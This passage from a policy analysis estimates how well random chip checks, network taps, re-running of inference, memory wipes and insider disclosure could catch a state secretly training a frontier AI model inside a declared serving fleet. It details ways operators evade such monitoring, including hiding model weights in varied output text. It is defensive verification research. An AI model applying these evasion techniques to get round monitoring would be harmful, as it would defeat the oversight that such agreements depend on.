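Gargiulo and Kulp find that training is particularly recognisable by the optimizer update, when the chip applies the averaged corrections to the parameters. In a slow run, these updates are rare. With the batch size assumed earlier, the reference job makes one every 110 seconds, and a job on 0.1% of the fleet makes one about every 18 minutes. A five-second recording would contain an update less than 5% of the time for the reference job and less than 0.5% of the time for the thinner one. If the detector relied on updates alone, a 95% chance of detection would require about 17 checks a day for the reference job and 170 for the thinner one (own arithmetic).

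So the central result can fail if a check is too short, but the verifier can record for longer. Two minutes would cover a full step of the reference job, and twenty minutes would cover a full step of the thinner one. Detectors probably also use other differences between training and inference, so the loss would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

If the job shares chips with live serving, checks could also become less likely to recognize it, because the two signals mix. But sharing spreads the job over more chips, so a random check is more likely to land on one running it. At the training speed measured for one shared system, the reference run would occupy part of 80,000 chips, or about 31 fleet-days instead of 3.9. The chance of recognizing the job on a checked chip could therefore fall to an eighth of its former level before sharing helped the state avoid detection (own arithmetic).

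Other groups are testing related signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own performance readings, and its test set contains 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. An operator can falsify such readings more easily than those from an outside sensor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares an H200's current with the work the operator declared, using recordings that include training hidden within declared serving. All this work is at an early stage. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report notes that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an operator who tries to fool them.

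### Recording what enters and leaves

Network taps provide more specific evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world through a device on each data link. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic and their arrival times, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick a hash at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for inspection in a sealed facility.

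Glass splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. The device also standardises the timing and technical labels of outgoing messages, so the operator has fewer places to hide information.

If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with probability

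detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 challenges and 0.1% false records, the chance of finding a false record is 96%, however much traffic the cluster handles. The chance of catching hidden training in progress is a different matter, because a job that stays inside the cluster creates no outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the boundary don't directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results. The check would find the slow run when the state tried to move the finished model out or use it to answer outside requests.

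Even re-running requests can miss hidden information, because language models often produce slightly different outputs from the same input, and an operator could use this variation to hide data in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 busy chips could still leak 40 Mbit/s this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. At that rate, sending out the reference model's parameters, which take up about 1.8 TB, would take just over four days (own arithmetic).

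Taps on the links between servers would come closer to sampling chip-time, because they would capture the results that training chips exchange. The researchers leave those taps to later work. The boundary device still needs tests on real hardware. Their software simulation handled only about 39 Mbit/s, though they argue that existing network equipment already runs at the required speeds. Baker and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to establish, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

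### Re-running declared requests

To match a chip at a given moment to a declared piece of work, the verifier needs records of which request each chip was processing at any time. The operator must then provide that request, the answer and the exact settings. A computer trusted by the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the chip was training at that moment, the operator must admit it, claim that the chip was idle, or provide a request that the chip never processed.

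Rounding makes the comparison difficult. Computers can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, which may change a word in the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The verifier takes the request, the answer, the declared model and the settings, including the starting value for any random choices, and computes a score for how far the answer differs from the model's recomputed predictions. A large score suggests that the operator used another model, a different number format or other settings.

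The most useful measured rates come from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which looks for model parameters hidden in answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity available for hidden information, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In the paper's example, copying out a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 40 Mbit/s estimate above applies this result to a much larger fleet, where even a low percentage can allow a fast leak.

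Reproducing outputs bit for bit would close most of the gap. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can do this without slowing the service on Nvidia systems that avoid one class of operation. The operator has to record details such as the chip model, the exact parameters and how many requests the chip processed together. Checking enough samples would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, whatever the size of the fleet.

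Re-running declared requests can confirm that they are genuine, but it can't show what the chip did between them. A chip might process a genuine request in half the time the operator claims and train in the rest, or train during a period declared idle. The verifier therefore has to check how long each request takes and combine sampling with some accounting of the chips' total use. Power readings from chips declared idle would also help, since training draws a lot of power.

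Text generation for reinforcement learning resembles serving, so inspectors who find a chip generating text must establish which model produced it and whether any job then used it to change a model's parameters.

### Checking and wiping memory

A training chip's memory holds corrections and other data that serving doesn't need, so a trustworthy copy of that memory would be strong evidence of training. Shavit's snapshots are meant to provide such a copy, but the verifier may not trust the chip's report of its own memory.

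An alternative is to force the chip to erase its memory. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how to do this in AI clusters with a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill all the memory and later asks for them back. The chip can return them only if it stored them, which leaves no room for anything else. The result is a pass or a fail. The operator then reloads an approved model and resumes serving.

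Guessing that many random numbers is practically impossible, so the main source of error is memory that the test doesn't reach. samdorey says a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. The aim is to finish the test in minutes rather than hours or days, because the chips can't serve users while it runs. Disks make this harder because they hold far more data than a chip's fast memory and take longer to fill.

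Wiping a few random servers would hardly disrupt the slow run. Ten wipes a day would hit the reference job about once every ten days, while ordinary faults already interrupt a job of that size nearly five times a day (own arithmetic). Wipes could work only if they reached the whole fleet often and the state running the job had trouble saving its work elsewhere. Bandwidth limits could make saving harder. At 1 Gbit/s, the reference model's full training state of 15 TB would take 33 hours to leave a pod, which is too long if the pod is wiped daily (own arithmetic). A smaller saved copy would transfer faster, so the two measures together might only slow the run. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a working fleet.

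### False alarms

A check that is right 97% of the time is less reliable than it sounds, because very few checks land on the forbidden job. Suppose a check recognises training 97% of the time and wrongly reports it on 3% of honest chips. These illustrative rates are based on the accuracy of the H200 detector, whose errors may not be split evenly between missed training and false alarms. The table gives the expected results of one check a day for 389 days (own arithmetic).

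| | Honest fleet | Fleet with the reference job |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that land on the job | 0 | 3.9 |
| Correct alarms | 0 | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 11.7 | 11.6 |

Even when the state is cheating, only a quarter of the alarms are correct. If the verifier initially puts the chance that the fleet contains a hidden training job at 5%, a single alarm should raise it to only 6.5%, so accusing a state on that basis would be reckless.

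The verifier could instead count alarms and look for an excess. The expected excess is less than four, but chance alone moves an honest fleet's total by more than three in either direction. To get a 95% chance of detection with 5% false accusations, the verifier would need about nine checks a day for the reference job and about 91 for the same run on 0.1% of the fleet (own arithmetic). With this method, spreading the run thinner helps the state, because honest chips produce more false alarms over the longer run while the number of correct alarms stays the same. The central result of this section therefore holds only if the verifier can investigate alarms one by one.

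A second, independent check could rule out most false alarms. Suppose the verifier re-runs the chip's recorded work after each alarm, and this check catches 90% of real training but wrongly fails only one honest chip in 10,000. An honest fleet would then have about a 0.1% chance of a confirmed false alarm over the whole 389 days. A fleet with the reference job would produce 3.4 confirmed alarms on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. The verifier who started with a 5% estimate that the fleet was training would be more than 99% sure after one confirmed alarm (own arithmetic). This assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If an unusual but lawful workload sets off both, the second check adds little.

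Following up on alarms takes staff and equipment. At the 77 checks a day needed to detect a 10^24 FLOP run, a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce more than 800 false alarms a year in a fleet with no hidden training (own arithmetic).

Following up a failed check also means deciding what or who is to blame. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, proposes a system of taps and sealed inspection facilities. It points out that a hash mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a stray bit or a mistake in the inspection software. A state could cheat with little risk if it could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every mismatch as a violation won't last. The paper therefore calls for tests that find the common causes of false alarms in advance, and for an agreed procedure in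 which the operator reveals progressively more until both sides can settle the cause.

### Protecting what inspectors examine

The main political objection to these checks is that they would expose secrets. A chip's memory may contain a company's most valuable model, and the requests it processes may include private conversations or military work. A government might reasonably suspect that the other side wanted inspections to steal these secrets.

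The usual reply is that the verifier doesn't need to see the data to get an answer. As Lawfare explains, privacy-preserving methods can let one party run an agreed program on its own private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. In the proposals above, the verifier holds hashes until it chooses a sample. The operator then enters the sampled data into a sealed facility that reports only what the two sides agreed in advance, such as a pass or a fail.

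The hard part is providing computers for that facility that the verifier trusts to calculate correctly and the operator trusts not to leak information. Shavit suggests a neutral cluster that both sides oversee, without persistent storage or any connection to the outside. The working paper on low-trust verification assumes that neither government would accept the other's chips even after inspecting them. It proposes that separate computers repeat the same calculation, with physical barriers controlling what information leaves. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and unannounced inspections to stop leaks, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. That estimate is for a design and excludes the cost of guards and inspectors.

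Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a shared facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In 2023 Shavit considered such proofs too slow for long stretches of training on models with billions of parameters, but Peigné and colleagues now argue that they are possible for frontier training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* aims to prove less. It defines a property that inference has and frontier training lacks, and offers ways to check for it without learning what the work was.

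Sampling also limits exposure, since the verifier never needs to see most of the fleet's work. For a 10^24 FLOP run, the verifier would have to open the records of 77 chip-moments a day if its checks always recognized training, and 7,700 if they recognized it only 1% of the time.

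## Whether discovery would come in time

The verifier can look for a secret job by checking chips at random, and the people running the job can also give it away. A long run gives them more time to talk, defect or make a mistake. But discovery helps the verifier much less if the state already has a copy of the model.

### Who would have to know

Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's public list for GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's for Gemini. The lists follow different rules about whom to include and probably leave out most data-centre staff. GPT-4 had only 85 core contributors, so a secret team could be smaller. A few hundred people is therefore a reasonable guess for the reference run.

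If a state misuses a declared cluster, Baker and colleagues expect the people who know to be the researchers and engineers involved, the officials who ordered it, the cluster's managers and anyone working to defeat the monitoring. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, chip and power suppliers, and finance staff, so a slow run in a declared fleet has fewer potential witnesses. MIRI expects visiting technicians to reveal a network of hidden sites, but technicians have a lawful reason to visit a declared fleet.

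Repairs leave records. At Llama 3's failure rate, the reference job would have more than 1,800 interruptions, though a fleet of a million chips would have about 470 every day (own arithmetic). A technician may see nothing odd in recording a repair for an unfamiliar job, but inspectors could later compare the record with the declared work.

The team may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. Even if AI does all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as the project's leaders and the staff who maintain the data centre.

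### A simple model of disclosure

Let N be the number of people who know, T the length of the run in years, and λ the chance that any one of them reveals it in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. If people act independently,

chance of disclosure = 1 − e^(−N × T × λ)

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a model of the same form for secret bomb programmes. The paper adds up a yearly risk over ten years and converts the total into a probability. The total ranges from about 0.17 to 1.44 between scenarios, which corresponds to a probability of 16% to 76%.

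The next table applies the formula to the 389 days of the reference run (own arithmetic).

| Yearly rate per person | 100 people | 300 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 96% | nearly 100% |

The number of people and the rate have equal weight in the formula. A verifier can guess the team's size to within a factor of about three, but the rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so almost all the uncertainty in the answer comes from the rate.

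Disclosure, unlike detection through accounting, becomes more likely when a state spreads its job more thinly, because the state uses fewer chips at a time but needs nearly the same team for longer. With 300 people and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of disclosure is 6% if the state takes 5% of the fleet for 78 days, 27% in the reference case, and 96% if it takes 0.1% for 10.7 years. Staff turnover increases the exposure, because people who leave still know about the job. If 15% of the team left and were replaced each year, total exposure would rise by 8% in the reference case and by 80% over 10.7 years (own arithmetic).

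But a verifier who doesn't know the rate should expect less from a long wait than these figures suggest. If it considers the four rates in the table equally likely, the average chance of disclosure for a team of 300 is 32% in the first 389 days. If nothing comes out in that time, the low rates become more plausible, and the chance for the next 389 days drops to 10% (own arithmetic). Years without a disclosure could mean either that there is no secret project or that the state is good at keeping it secret.

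### What past secrets suggest about the rate

Strict secrecy failed at wartime Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a town that appeared on no map, with cover stories for its scientists. At least four people there still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If the laboratory averaged 2,000 staff over two and a half years, that is about 8 disclosures per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 300 would have a 23% chance of disclosure during the reference run (own arithmetic).

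The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secrets much better. The treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, but the programme's scale stayed hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. It employed tens of thousands of people. Assuming 30,000 staff over 14 years and one decisive disclosure, the rate is about 1 in 400,000 per person per year, which implies a less than 0.1% chance of disclosure for the reference run (own arithmetic).

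These two rates differ by a factor of more than 300, and neither is a good measurement. Many staff in both programmes knew little about the purpose of their work, so the rate among people who could have revealed something important was higher. Western governments also had earlier suspicions about the Soviet programme. The Los Alamos spies reported to a government that kept what it learned secret, so a leak to one intelligence service doesn't necessarily lead to a public accusation.

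The historical record also omits any spies who were never caught, who would make the true rate higher than the known cases suggest, and any secret programmes that were never discovered, which would make it lower. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, points out that organisations underestimate covert insiders because they may never find the best ones.

Nuclear inspections provide broader but less precise evidence. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Every programme behind those sites was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, though Iraq came close despite inspections. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, but it has faced few known attempts. This record is somewhat reassuring about long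 projects that need special buildings and materials, but a thirteen-month training job in an existing data centre gives intelligence services much less to notice.

Recent estimates for secret AI projects mostly concern hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after tracing, and says that public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Neither source estimates how likely each participant is to reveal the project.

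The rate may also be changing. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the results with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. It also says counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will meet their sources. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

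An agreement could try to raise the rate of discovery. The MIRI draft relies mainly on its members' intelligence services for information about secret projects, and it protects whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think people inside a forbidden project may come forward because they fear what they are building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and sting operations that offer researchers work on a fake covert project. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

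Paying whistleblowers can help where courts work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A reward is less tempting to someone who can't leave the country or whose family would suffer if they reported, so Baker and colleagues also include asylum as an incentive.

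The harder problem in a closed state is getting a message out, because the government may watch employees and control their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same length of time, so a whistleblower would not stand out. Each employee would use a supervised computer to check the official declarations about their own work. This could expose a false declaration even if the employee had never heard of the secret job. The two sides would agree beforehand which questions were permitted, to protect trade secrets.

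This seems the most useful of the personnel measures against a slow run, because it reaches the managers of the serving fleet as well as the secret team. It depends on the state sending the right people. Inspectors can compare the list with publications and normal staffing levels, but people who never publish are easy to leave off it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these incentives would overcome a major effort to divide up knowledge and select loyal staff, and they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence would be. But these measures need no new technology, so an agreement could use them from the start.

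### How quickly the verifier needs to know

Nuclear safeguards have a timeliness goal, a period within which inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA bases it on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

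Wasil and colleagues would call a warning about AI early if it came before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. The next table shows how much of each run a state using 1% of the reference fleet would have finished by the end of each of the three nuclear periods (own arithmetic).

| Size of run | After one month | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | finished on day 4 | finished | finished |
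| 10^25 FLOP | 77% | finished | finished |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | 23% | 94% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2% | 5% | 19% |

Discovery within three months would be a reasonable goal for a ban at 10^26 FLOP, because a quarter-finished run is still far below the threshold. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, discovery within any of the three periods would come too late to stop the smallest violations.

Random checks can meet the three-month goal if the verifier makes enough of them. One perfect check a day on the reference fleet would have a 60% chance of finding the reference job within 91 days, and 3.3 checks a day would raise that to 95%. Reaching 95% within one month would take ten checks a day. To find a run of 10^24 FLOP before it was half finished, the verifier would need about 154 checks a day (own arithmetic). The sequential accounting test described earlier is too slow for the three-month goal, because it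 takes about 170 days on average to detect the reference job. Disclosure could come at any time.

Early discovery gives the other parties less time than the table suggests, because a state that is caught could stop hiding. After three months, the reference run still needs about three fleet-days, so the state could finish it in about three days by using its whole fleet at the same utilisation. Starting from scratch would take four days (own arithmetic). Frequent failures would slow so large a job, but the other parties would still have weeks at most. Bandwidth limits would give them more time, because replacing the slow equipment across a large fleet takes time.

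### What remains after inspectors stop a run

A partly trained model is already useful. After 91 days, the reference job has performed 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 23 times the MIRI draft's limit. The model has seen only about 4.2 trillion of its 18 trillion tokens, so a smaller model trained with the same computation would probably be better (own arithmetic). The state could still give it a short final stage of training and use it.

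Inspectors can stop the job, but they can't prove that they have every copy of the model. The job saves a checkpoint many times a day, and the 1.8 TB of parameters fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a promise to delete the model would be almost impossible to verify. The state could serve a hidden copy on about 23 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or about 12 if it stores each parameter in one byte instead of two (own arithmetic). *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) says that a system which detects a run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

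Discovery still limits what the state can do next. Continuing the run takes at least 183 chips with enough memory, and finishing it within a few years takes thousands. Serving the model to many users also takes a large fleet. A verifier who knows where almost all chips are can watch for continued training or large-scale serving, but can't prevent small-scale use of a copied model.

### After an alarm

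A verifier that finds a result it can't explain can start by asking about it. Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission where the parties can ask each other for clarification, as in earlier arms control. If the answer isn't enough, the verifier can check the site, people or work in doubt more intensively. The extra checks take up the operator's time and attention, so they also encourage it to keep careful records.

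If a discrepancy comes from a faulty meter or bad software, inspectors should be able to make it disappear by replacing the part or correcting the program. A hidden job should keep producing discrepancies on different instruments. This is another reason to use unrelated checks, beyond the false alarms discussed in "What random checks of chips and workloads would find". A state's refusal to help settle the matter can also break the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may take such a refusal as a sign of a violation.

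Proof that a chip was used for training doesn't show who ordered it. A government could blame a company, an employee or a customer who rented the chips. An agreement can avoid most of this argument by making each state responsible for all training in its declared fleet, whoever started it. Intent then affects the penalty but not whether a violation took place.

A challenge inspection lets one party demand access to a site it suspects. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could each inspect sites at random or on suspicion. A few days' notice would allow little further progress on the reference run, which completes about a quarter of one percent a day, but it would put evidence at risk because a state could stop the job before inspectors arrive. Inspectors should therefore start from records that the operator has already committed to and can no longer change.

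Daley objects that detailed monitoring can improve assurance in one respect but make verification harder in another, because it reveals secrets as well as violations. For example, data on chip availability and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is, and a series of reports on total use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

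The objection applies strongly to the slow run, because a verifier looking for a run that uses 1% of a fleet needs the detailed records of use and repairs that Daley worries about. It is weaker against random sampling, where the verifier opens few records and receives only a pass or a fail. Daley proposes a similar approach, which he calls filterability, in which monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and the inspected state should be able to check what left the building. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state, and he expects such measures only to slow the cycle. He also gives no numbers, so negotiators can't use his argument to decide how much monitoring is too much.

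### Whether modest odds deter

A verifier may not need to catch every violation. A cheater who has to stay hidden for thirteen months risks its place in the agreement the whole time, and even modest odds of discovery might put it off. Let V be what the state gains from an undiscovered run, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance of that. Leaving out the cost of the run, cheating pays on average when

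(1 − p) × V > p × L, or p < V ÷ (V + L)

If the state would lose three times what it hopes to gain, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Disclosure alone would provide that chance with 300 people and a disclosure rate of 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the state would have to lose about 31 times its hoped-for gain to be deterred (own arithmetic).

This assumes that a state that is caught gains nothing, which isn't true if it keeps a copy. Let k be the share of V that it keeps. Cheating then pays when

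p < V ÷ ((1 − k) × V + L)

The table gives the chance of discovery needed to deter the state (own arithmetic).

| Loss if caught | Keeps nothing | Keeps half the value | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the gain | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 times the gain | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 11% | 11% |

An agreement with weak penalties needs early detection much more than one with strong penalties. A large penalty deters almost as well even if discovery comes late, but if the penalty is small, a state that expects to keep even half the value of the training may be impossible to deter, however good the checks are.

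Modest odds of discovery can deter a state, but the odds needed depend on V and L, which in turn depend on what the state believes about its rivals. Baker notes that weak verification also gives states a reason to cheat first, in case others do. Suppose a government in the 25% case comes to suspect a rival of secret training. Its own model now seems twice as valuable, and it has half as much to lose because the agreement may collapse anyway. The chance of discovery needed to deter it rises from 25% to 57% (own arithmetic). A chance that is high enough while the parties trust each other may therefore be too low in a crisis. But if lawful models would soon catch up, as in "What the delay and the chips cost", V is small and even a low chance of discovery may be enough.
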